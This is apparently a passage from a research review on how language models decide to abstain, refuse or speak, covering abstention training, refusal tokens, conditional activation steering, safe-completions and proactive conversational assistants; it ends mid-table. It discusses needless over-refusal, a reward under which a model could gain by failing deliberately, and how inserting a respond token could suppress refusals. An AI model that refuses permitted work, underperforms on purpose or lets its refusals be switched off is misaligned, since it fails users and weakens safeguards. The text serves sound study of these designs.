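Zhang and colleagues used three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which is trained to reason at length before answering. They tested each model without access to documents on three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Every method started from the same model and trained on the same questions. A language model marked the test answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 91% of a sample of 300.

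The first comparison was between TruthRL and selective answering on the untrained models. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, TruthRL's distinguishing ability was 84.3%. Among the scores used for selective answering, semantic entropy reached 84.6%, P(True) 74.8% and log-probability 59.5%. TruthRL still had the lower risk because its answering ability was higher in all nine combinations, by an average of 5.1 points. Training had taught it to abstain about as well as a good external score does, and the rest of its advantage came from knowing more answers.

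If so, a model trained only to answer correctly should do equally well when a separate score determines which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call this recipe TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The training gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows average risk at each abstention-trained model's coverage. UCPO is a variant of TruthRL that adjusts the credit for abstaining as training proceeds. The TruthRL row averages three reward settings.

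| Abstention training | Its risk (%) | Semantic entropy, untrained model (%) | TAPS with semantic entropy (%) | TAPS with a probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 27.4 | 31.2 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

Semantic entropy did better than R-Tuning and UCPO, even when applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL was stronger than those two, but TAPS with a probe still had a risk 1.5 points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's risk was five points lower. On the other two models, which don't reason at length, the two designs were practically level, with TAPS's risk 0.3 points higher.

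In an earlier comparison, a jointly trained model beat a gated one, probably mostly because it was better at answering. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied questions about who held a job or title at a given time, some of which had no answer. They trained a separate classifier to detect the unanswerable ones and used it as a gate for Qwen2.5-7B. On the easier questions, this system gave the expected response 11% of the time, compared with 43% for a much smaller model that had learned both to answer and to abstain through reinforcement learning. But the larger model had not been trained to answer such questions and scored only 9% without the gate, which could not make it better at answering.

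Accuracy training made all the models more accurate, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it sometimes damaged the confidence signals that the gate in the split design relies on. The damage was worst in Llama. On TriviaQA, at R-Tuning's coverage, the risk with semantic entropy rose from 7.1% to 9.7% after training, even though the model had become more accurate. With a probe, the risk fell from 8.2% to 6.0%, because Zhang and colleagues had refitted the probe to the trained model.

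The evidence comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, answering short questions from memory. The probes' training and test questions also came from the same datasets. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, retrieved documents and tasks that use tools for future work.

### Changing how often the model abstains

A developer who wants a more cautious TruthRL model can try raising the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r and the model has probability p of being right, it should answer only when the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, exceeds r. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore make the model answer only when its probability of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model with each reward. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage (the share of questions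 answered) varied by less than five percentage points. For Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, the opposite of the intended effect.

The reward is sometimes more effective. When Wei and colleagues tried the same three values on CRAG with retrieved documents, the abstention rate rose from 15% to 24% to 34%. But each value still required another training run. The clearest practical advantage of the split design is that its external threshold can be changed without retraining.

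A developer can also add a probe to a model already trained to abstain, but this can only lower coverage, because the model has written no answers to the questions it declined. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three question sets. The model's learned decisions to abstain may therefore reflect some information that the probe misses.

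### How training can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how abstention training can go much further wrong. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the internal score that determines a. In a simplified model with a separate v for each question, training changes v at the rate

**a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]**

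Here m is the expected reward for answering, compared with 0 for abstaining. The second term comes from a penalty of strength β that developers add to keep the model close to its original behaviour, where v was v₀. This penalty should pull the model back if it begins to abstain too much. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both terms, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore receives almost no signal to start again from either the reward or the penalty.

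If each question had its own v and the penalty were weak enough, the model would still learn approximately the right threshold. In a real network, the questions share parameters. If answering loses points on average, training on hard questions lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. As the model answers less, its average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

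Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mixture on which answering lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 other questions, all of which it could answer, fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer them, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as quickly, abstained for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered.

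The way GRPO scales rewards can add to the problem. Once a model rarely answers a question, a group of responses contains at most one answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that answer gets an advantage of the same size whether it is right or wrong, whatever the penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should learn to answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but in this situation training moves that threshold towards 50%. The same effect may help explain why changing TruthRL's reward made so little difference.

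Total collapse is not inevitable. TruthRL's coverage ranged from 19% to 92% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL's penalty of 1 corresponds to a 50% threshold, and that its training data may contain enough answerable questions for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. The mix of questions matters. Zhou and colleagues found that their model rarely abstained when 12% of its training questions were unanswerable, and abstained on everything when they raised the share to 50%.

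The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence. If conf is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

**α × Y + 1 − (Y − conf)²**

The squared term is lowest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. On its own, this term would also reward deliberate failure. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 and the deliberate failure still earns 1. Che and colleagues prove that with any α above 1, improving accuracy raises the average reward at every level of accuracy.

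The system then abstains only when it is in use, if the reported confidence falls below a threshold. With this method, coverage in the 1.5B model rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a linear probe, so they don't know whether a confidence stated in words would work. In this split design, the gate has its own objective but shares a network with the generator.

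### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

All these methods base abstention on confidence in the answer. But a question such as "Why did Einstein fail maths at school?" has no correct answer, because Einstein didn't fail maths, and a model may still explain the failure fluently every time. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) argues that a single confidence threshold does not distinguish between giving a wrong answer to a good question and answering a question that has no answer.

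Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on each model's output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. It was worse at detecting unanswerable questions, at 0.54 to 0.67. A probe of the models' internal activity reached 0.97 to 0.99 on that task.

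The near-perfect figures are misleading because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware tend to use different words from the answerable ones. A classifier that used only the question's words, with no language model, reached 0.87. Wagner therefore turned to CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the word-based classifier reached only 0.59. The internal probe fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, so its signal is real but moderate. The output probabilities were close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.58, and asking a model directly whether the assumption was sound gave 0.67 at best.

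Separate thresholds for questions and answers can help considerably. Wagner set limits on how often the system could answer unanswerable questions and how often it could give wrong answers. With the 8B model, a policy with two thresholds met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on answer confidence. But a single score that combined both signals kept 81%, so one threshold is enough if the score includes evidence about the question. Two thresholds do let an engineer see whether the system withheld an answer because the question looked faulty or because the answer looked wrong.

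This limits what Zhang and colleagues' results can show, because they tested factual questions with known answers. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, but a model that gives the same false explanation ten times would pass that check too.

### Saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" is of little use to someone whose question lacks a detail. If a maths problem asks for x² + y but never defines y, the response should say that y is undefined. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a 3B model to decide whether to abstain and to write the explanation together. On an unanswerable question, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it correctly identified what is missing. On an answerable question, it receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

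On the test set, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9% to 68%. The share on which it both abstained and correctly explained why rose from less than 1% to 55%, compared with 47% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. This is the best argument in this section for training a model to decide whether to abstain and what to say together. If y is undefined, for example, that fact is both the reason to abstain and the content of the reply, and a gate that outputs only a low score discards it.

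The joint reward was only part of the cause. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on written examples of good explanations. Without those examples, it still declined 65% of the unanswerable questions but correctly explained only 9%. Without the extra reward for explanations, it correctly explained 50%, compared with 55% for the full method.

Learning to abstain also reduced the share of answerable questions the model got right. The finished model declined 20% of them and got 57% right, while a version trained without unanswerable questions almost never abstained and got 68% right. Among the questions each model answered, the finished model was slightly more accurate, at 72% compared with 68%.

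Liang and colleagues did not compare their model with a split design that also writes explanations, although such a design is possible. Wagner found that a model told to check every question for false assumptions objected to sound and unsound questions alike. When the internal probe was used to select which questions got that instruction, the share of justified objections tripled. In that system, the probe determined when to object and the model wrote the objection.

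### Stopping partway through

A gate that runs only after the answer is finished can't save the computation used to produce it, which matters when a model writes pages of reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) runs the gate during the reasoning. After every token, a small probe estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. The system stops when the estimate falls below the value of the fallback, such as passing the problem to a person. For example, if the fallback is worth 0.6 of a correct answer and the estimate drops from 0.7 to 0.45 after a mistake in the algebra, the system stops there.

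Davidov and colleagues proved that, with perfect estimates, this rule is never worse on average than always finishing. It can still be worse than checking once at a later point, because stopping early discards some attempts that would have recovered from a bad start.

They compared the rule, which checks continuously, with gates that decide before the reasoning starts or at one fixed point within it, using maths problems. Without abstaining, Phi-3-mini answered 16% of competition problems correctly. When each method kept only 10% of the attempts, 64% of the kept answers were right with the continuous check and 34% with the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered 43% correctly without abstaining, the figures were 91% and 75%. The continuous check saved fewer tokens than a gate at the start, but at this abstention rate it saved at least 92% as many.

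One of the alternatives was a model fine-tuned to produce explicit tokens for abstaining or continuing, which returns the decision to the generator. Using those tokens often worked no better than never abstaining. The probe also transferred well from school maths to the competition problems, where it performed almost as well as a probe trained on them. By contrast, the model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the easier questions about dates declined only 11 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in a general reading test. Before that training, it had declined 1,266 of them, but it had also declined many answerable questions, so part of the change was a general shift towards answering.

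## Refusals switched by a token or a vector

A model's confidence in an answer doesn't indicate whether it should refuse on safety grounds. Two designs use a single language model but let engineers read and change its decision to refuse. One places the decision in a token at the start of the reply. The other tests the model's internal activity as it processes the request, and pushes that activity towards refusal if the test is positive.

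### One token before every reply

An ordinary chat model can begin a refusal with "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "Unfortunately" or dozens of other openings, so its probability of refusing is spread across them. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, concentrated it in a single token. They put a refuse token before each training response that declined a request and a respond token before every other response. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the token from the request, and the rest of the reply from the request and the token.

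At run time, the model computes the probability of the refuse token from the request. If that probability exceeds a threshold T, the system inserts the refuse token; otherwise it inserts the respond token. The model then generates the rest of the response. As with an external confidence threshold, changing T requires no retraining.

This is barely a split design, because the gate and the generator share a network and a training objective, as they do in models that emit a silent token in conversation. But the decision now has a fixed position and a numerical value.

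Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary chat data plus CoCoNot, a collection that includes about 10,000 refusals in five categories. The refused requests are unsafe, are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person, for example by asking for its opinion. They also added about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble these requests but should be answered. The test had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 contrast requests to answer, and another language model judged the replies.

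Even without a threshold, training with the two tokens reduced wrongful refusals of contrast requests from 18.2% to 13.3%, and correct refusals rose slightly in every category. The contrast examples had a larger effect, since a model trained without them wrongly refused 31.8% of contrast requests when the tokens were absent and 32.9% when they were present. The tokens also helped Llama 3.1, but they raised wrongful refusals in a Mistral model from 12.1% to 14.5%. The threshold is therefore the main reason to use the tokens.

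A separate refuse token for each category allows finer control. If the most probable refuse token belongs to a category the engineer selected and has a probability above T, the system inserts it. Otherwise, the system inserts the most probable token of any kind. With T at 0.1 for two categories, refusals rose from 85.6% to 93.6% for indeterminate questions and from 85.2% to 90.1% for requests that treat the model as a person. Wrongful refusals rose from 11.6% to 11.9%, whereas the same threshold on a single refuse token raised them from 13.3% to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same requests on which they reported these results, so the gain might be smaller on new requests.

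The categories also overlap. Suppressing the token for requests that treat the model as a person did little to stop the model from refusing them. A request for stock tips, for instance, may also need live data or count as unsafe, so the model could refuse it under another token.

### How firmly the token holds

After a refuse token, the model refused in 1,019 of 1,048 replies. In many of the exceptions, it gave a disclaimer and then answered, for example by saying that an AI has no opinions and then summarizing the scientific consensus. After a respond token, it still refused in 46 of 323 replies.

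With the refuse token switched off entirely, the model still refused 63.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. It refused 90.5% when the token was available. Evidently, part of the decision to refuse is made in the generator. That is reassuring if the gate makes a mistake, but it means that the threshold controls only part of the behaviour that an engineer might want to set.

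The token's probability is also a poor estimate of how often the model refuses. The average gap between predicted and actual refusal rates was 27 percentage points, and 23 after a standard rescaling. Even if the rates matched perfectly, the refusals might not be justified. An engineer therefore can't use Horvitz's rule to calculate T from how bad each of the two mistakes is, and has to find T by trial on labelled requests.

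A user who could insert the respond token could easily suppress refusals, so Jain and colleagues say that a public interface should not give users access to the token.

### A test and a push inside the network

As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. *Activation steering* changes the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the hidden state. Adding a vector that represents refusal makes the model refuse nearly every request. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a method that uses two vectors and steers the model only when a condition is met.

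The *behaviour vector* v pushes the model towards refusal. To find it, Lee and colleagues paired ordinary instructions with openings that refused or complied, recorded the hidden states, and took the direction along which the two sets differed most. The *condition vector* c comes from a similar comparison between harmful and harmless prompts. With h for the hidden state, the update is

**h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v**

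Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The function f is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and c = (1, 0). The part of h along c is (3, 0), and its similarity to h is 3/5, or 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the gate opens. With v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the new state is (3, 6). A state of (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24, so it stays unchanged. The system checks the similarity once, after it has processed the prompt. If the gate opens, the system adds αv at the chosen layers for every token of the reply.

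Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates, in per cent, for four of the models.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
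| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The gate kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all the needless ones. An engineer can also combine conditions into rules, such as refusing if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, so a health assistant could decline any request that isn't about health. This works better for subjects that are clearly different from others.

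The settings need careful tuning. For Hermes 2 Pro, a search over layers, thresholds and directions of comparison led to a check at layer 7 and a gate that opens when the similarity is *below* 0.048. Useful thresholds for that model lay between 0 and 0.1, while Zephyr's harmfulness check worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule is easy to state, but these numbers are hard for a person to interpret.

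### What happened on other prompts

The harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' test were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Few could be mistaken for harmful requests, and they came from the same collection as the harmless prompts used to build the condition vector. Two teams have since tested CAST on more difficult material.

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used Lee and colleagues' search procedure to set up the gate for Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the model on school maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% because the gate opened on many of the problems. The vector presumably separates harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and maths problems resemble neither.

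In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started with prompts that had drawn harmful answers from each model. They generated harmful variants of each prompt, along with harmless requests that shared its structure or key words. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST raised refusals of the harmful prompts and their variants from 31% to 82%, but the share of these harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97% to 71%. Steering without a gate cut that share to 48%, so the gate helped, but far less than the original tests suggested. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the drop in answers to harmless requests.

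Kwon and colleagues' own gate averages a similarity over all layers, so it depends less on one delicate setting. With their method, accuracy on the maths problems stayed at 74.3%. In a separate test of the gate, 96% of the requests that opened it were harmful, though it missed 23% of the harmful ones. The gate detects a tendency to refuse, which models may represent separately from harm, so it probably opens mostly where the model would have refused anyway. The steered Llama refused no more harmful requests than the original on any of four test sets, but steering improved what it wrote after refusing.

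Once its gate opens, CAST adds every component of the behaviour vector. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate for each component. One test, run in advance, keeps only the components whose values reliably distinguish unwanted text from acceptable text. A second test, run at every token, allows a change to a component only if its current value is more typical of unwanted text. In tests on toxic language, with a limit on how much general ability the model could lose, CAST cut Gemma 3 4B's toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.7%, and the extra gates cut them to 2.1%. Adding the gates to DSAS, which varies the strength of the intervention continuously, cut the rate from 3.5% to 0.5%.

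Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, explain part of the damage that steering can do to a model's abilities. In the kind of steering they studied, the vector draws the model's attention away from the few words it needs for reasoning or retrieval. Removing the parts of the vector most responsible for this reduced the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the intended effect.

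Improving the steering method can't correct a detector's mistakes about when to steer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared steering with a canned refusal, using the same detector of harmful requests for both. On harmless requests that were hard to tell from harmful ones, the canned refusal system refused 47.5% and the steering system refused 46.3%. Both gave equal protection against attacks. If the only intervention is a refusal, the way it is generated makes almost no difference, and the system is about as good as its detector.

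Using a separate behaviour vector for each kind of refusal seems to give little extra control over whether the model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between proper and needless refusals. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. This supports Lee and colleagues' design, in which the conditions distinguish between categories and the same behaviour vector is used for all of them. However, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning with category refusal tokens produced separate directions that did allow control by category.

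### When a partial answer is best

A yes-or-no gate on the request assumes that the right response is either a full answer or none. Suppose a stranger asks how a certain kind of break-in works, and p is the probability of misuse. A full answer is worth 10 points with a legitimate user and costs 40 with a malicious one. A general answer, which leaves out the operational details, is worth 6 and costs 2. A refusal is worth nothing either way. The expected values are

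full answer = 10(1 − p) − 40p

general answer = 6(1 − p) − 2p

A binary gate should give the full answer when p is below 0.2 and refuse when it is higher. If a general answer is also available, it is the best choice when p is between about 0.1 and 0.75. Its advantage over the binary gate is largest at p = 0.2, where the general answer has an expected value of 4.4 and both the full answer and refusal have an expected value of zero.

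In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave o3, a model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused outright the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. They propose instead training the model on the safety of what it writes, with less weight on guessing the user's intent. The model should still refuse when a user clearly states a harmful intent.

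Training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a *safe-completion* that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then scores the final response with

**r = h × s**

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. A complete answer with dangerous details might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a careful general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6.

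Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety limits, but multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s doesn't enforce a strict limit. A response with h = 1 and a minor violation that lowers s to 0.7 gets a higher reward than the careful general answer. How well the reward works depends on how severely the grader marks small violations.

The best-controlled evidence comes from two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. It was about as safe as the refusal-trained version on the rest, and its safe responses were more helpful. Human reviewers, who worked without OpenAI's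 policy, rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests, but the models differ in many other ways. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 15% could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

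These results are evidence against a binary choice. They provide much less evidence about separating the gate from the generator, because the refusal-trained models also combined the two.

### A gate with more than two settings

A decision token can take more than two values. A model could learn one token for a full answer, one for a general answer, one for a safer version of the task and one for a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues' first training stage teaches a similar choice, though their reward depends only on the final response. Explicit tokens would let a developer count how often the model chose each action and set a threshold for each. They would also remove the objection that a gate cannot select a partial answer.

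The remaining difficulty is that the value of a partial answer depends on its wording. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models on them. They sorted the responses to dual-use requests by type, and another model judged whether each response was safe. High-level answers to the original request were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, 19% of its responses were unsafe. The models may have given general answers to the riskier requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that generality is useless. But it does undermine the small penalty my example gave to a general answer, and a gate that relied on such a figure would choose general answers too often.

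ಠ

Kwon and colleagues' system also shows this difficulty. Once its gate opens, it pushes the model towards refusal at the start of the reply, then gradually shifts the push towards explanations and alternatives. With Llama 3.1, the share of harmful requests that received a safe alternative rose from 22% to 61%. The share that received an unsafe alternative also rose, from about 2% to 13%, because a model that writes more after refusing has more chances to include something harmful. Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, showed no gain in safe alternatives.

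Small changes of wording can also change whether a model responds safely. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five phrasings of every dual-use request, and in 25% of cases some phrasings drew safe responses and others unsafe ones. For the requests that had drawn unsafe responses, they then asked each model whether an unrestricted answer, a restricted answer or a refusal would be appropriate. Some models often chose the unrestricted answer, apparently because they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often recognised that the request called for restraint, although they had included unsafe details when they answered it. A gate with more settings could help when a model misses the risk, but if the model recognises the risk and writes the details anyway, the system needs to check the draft itself.

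## Deciding when to speak in a live conversation

An assistant that listens to other people's conversation gets no request, so it must decide at every pause whether to speak. Silence is usually right, but how often depends on the people as well as on the events. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings in which an instructor watched through a learner's wearable camera and guided them through a physical task. In one collection, the learners had read the recipe in advance, and the instructors said nothing after 70% of completed steps. In the other, the learners relied on the instructor throughout, and the instructors said nothing after only 22% of completed steps. A rule such as "speak when a step is finished" would work fairly well in the second collection and badly in the first.

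### A small gate and a larger generator

*LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that whispers one to three words into a headset, such as a date the wearer is struggling to remember. The system transcribes the conversation and adds a marker for every half-second of silence. At each marker, a 1B-parameter language model makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to offer a hint. If the decision is yes, an 8B model writes the hint, using the conversation and a short profile of the wearer. This cut processing time by at least 64% compared with running one large model continuously.

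Chen and colleagues trained both models on conversations that Claude had written, including the hints. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the gate had 73–76% precision and 72–78% recall. Both rose to around 90% when hints one turn early or late counted as correct. The lenient figures may be fairer, since a hint is often just as useful a moment later.

LlamaPIE's gate takes little compute, but it does not fully separate deciding whether to speak from deciding what to say, because the generator can still withhold a hint after the gate opens. A quarter of the generator's training examples came from points where no hint belonged, and these trained it to end its output immediately. On 100 recorded mock job interviews, the gate opened 222 times and the generator produced 101 hints. When half of the training examples were of this kind, it produced 28 hints, and GPT-4o, acting as judge,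 gave them a lower average score.

The gate also needs a record of what the assistant has already said. Without the earlier hints, it opened 530 times on the same interviews. The generator rejected most of these extra openings, but each one still used the large model.

In another test, Chen and colleagues removed the gate and triggered the generator at exactly the right moments. The average score for its hints rose by only 0.15 on a five-point scale. This understates the harm a poor gate does, because the judge scored only the hints that the system gave, so missed moments did not lower the average.

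Fifteen people then used LlamaPIE while answering questions about material they had just tried to memorise. They got 37% of the answers right unaided, 87% with LlamaPIE and 89% when they could consult GPT-4o on a web page. On average, they began to answer after about 5 seconds with LlamaPIE and 13 seconds when they had to ask GPT-4o, and they found LlamaPIE much less disruptive. This is good evidence for unprompted help, but a single model might have timed the hints just as well.

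### One model or two for the same discussion

Patel and colleagues made that comparison for written group discussions. Their joint design is a Llama 3 8B model that produces either a silent token or a contribution after each turn. Its training loss is

**−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)**

where the sum covers the N tokens that are either silent tokens or part of a contribution. A turn that calls for silence adds one term to the sum. A contribution of 40 tokens adds 40 terms, although only the first token determines whether the model speaks.

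The split design uses RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, as the gate. With y equal to 1 when the assistant should speak and p for the gate's estimate of that probability, its loss is

**−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]**

so each turn counts once, whatever the length of the contribution. A separate Llama 3 8B generator learns only from the contributions:

**−Σ log P(token | discussion, earlier tokens of the contribution)**

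| | Joint design | Split design |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent when silence was right | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Perplexity of contributions (lower is better) | 2.57 | 2.54 |
| Time per turn | 30.1 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Memory | 15.5 GB | 0.47 GB |

The two generators had nearly equal perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a reference text. The gates differed more. In 100 turns that called for silence, the joint model would interrupt about three times and the split system about seven.

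That doesn't show that the joint model had the better sense of timing. The accuracy figure covers only turns on which silence was right, so a model that never spoke would score 100%, and Patel and colleagues give no matching figure for missed opportunities to speak. They kept the data and the generator's base model the same, but they made the gate smaller as well as separate, so an 8B model used only as a gate might have matched the joint design. The time and memory figures also appear to cover the small classifier alone, because an 8B generator would not normally fit into 0.47 GB. The saving applies to the many silent turns, but the system still has to run the large model whenever the gate opens.

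### Scoring both decisions together

A fuller test must count missed moments, needless interruptions and bad content. Talukder and Haque provided such a test in October 2026, using 28,058 pauses from LlamaPIE's conversations. A hint was due at 3,356 of them (11.96%).

Let T be the number of pauses that need a hint, F the number of those at which the gate opens, and M the number at which the generator then writes exactly the reference hint. The share of needs that the system meets is M/T, which factors as

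**M/T = (F/T) × (M/F)**

The end-to-end score is the product of the gate's recall and the generator's accuracy on the cases the gate passes to it. In Talukder and Haque's reconstruction of LlamaPIE, which had a 1B gate and a 1B generator, recall was 0.839 and accuracy was 0.312, giving a score of 0.2619. With a perfect gate, the same generator would score 0.2971. Papers that test a generator only at the right moments report this perfect-gate score, which no real system with that generator would reach.

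The generator did better on the pauses the gate caught (31%) than it would have on those the gate missed (22%), so multiplying the ceiling by the gate's recall gives a figure that is too low (0.249). Perhaps a conversation that makes a need obvious also makes the right hint easier to find.

False alarms don't enter M/T at all. A gate that opened at every pause would reach the ceiling of 0.2971, but fewer than 4% of its hints would be right. Talukder and Haque therefore also report end-to-end precision, which divides M by all the hints given. In their test the system gave 3,682 hints:

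| Outcome | Hints |
|---|---|
| No hint was due | 866 |
| Right moment, different words from the reference | 1,937 |
| Right moment, exact match | 879 |

Precision was 879/3,682, or 0.2387. A stricter threshold, which opened the gate at only 1% of the pauses where silence was right, raised precision to 0.301 but cut the share of needs met to 0.212.

By this measure, poor wording lowered the score more than poor timing did. A perfect gate would raise the score by only 3.5 percentage points, while a perfect generator behind the existing gate would raise it to 0.839. Exact match is a harsh standard, though, because it counts a good synonym as a failure. Removing the wearer's profile affected the generator most, cutting an 8B generator's exact-match rate from 29% to 5%. Moving from a 1B to an 8B generator made no difference on this measure.

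The gate's training also mattered. A general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether to speak ranked the pauses only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. Trained gates did far better, but they had learned where a language model had placed hints in invented conversations. On recordings of real meetings, a trained gate reached an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.829 for a baseline that used only observable metadata.

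Training a gate separately also did not ensure that it was well calibrated. The gate that was best at ranking had the worst calibration, with an average gap of 30 percentage points between predicted and observed frequencies, compared with four points for the best-calibrated gate. To limit false alarms to 2% of silent pauses, an engineer would have to set the threshold at 0.21 for one gate and 0.73 for another, so replacing the gate means resetting the threshold.

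### Reading the gate from a middle layer

The two-model system reads the conversation once to decide whether to speak and again to write the hint. Talukder and Haque's alternative is the single 1B decoder mentioned earlier, which takes its gate score from a middle layer and finishes the computation only if the gate opens. Let k be the layer where the gate sits, L the total number of layers, and g a variable that is 1 when the gate opens and 0 otherwise. In units of one full pass through the model, reading the prompt costs

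single decoder = k/L + g × (1 − k/L)

two models = 1 + g × c

where c is the cost of the generator's pass. With the gate at layer 6 of 16, a silent pause costs 0.375 of a pass. If the gate opens at 13 pauses in 100, the single decoder needs about 46 passes and a pair of 1B models needs 113. The measured saving was smaller, at 1.76 times. One likely reason is that the single decoder reads the wearer's profile at every pause, which nearly doubles the length of its prompt.

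| System | Gate F1 | Needs met | Precision | Hours for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
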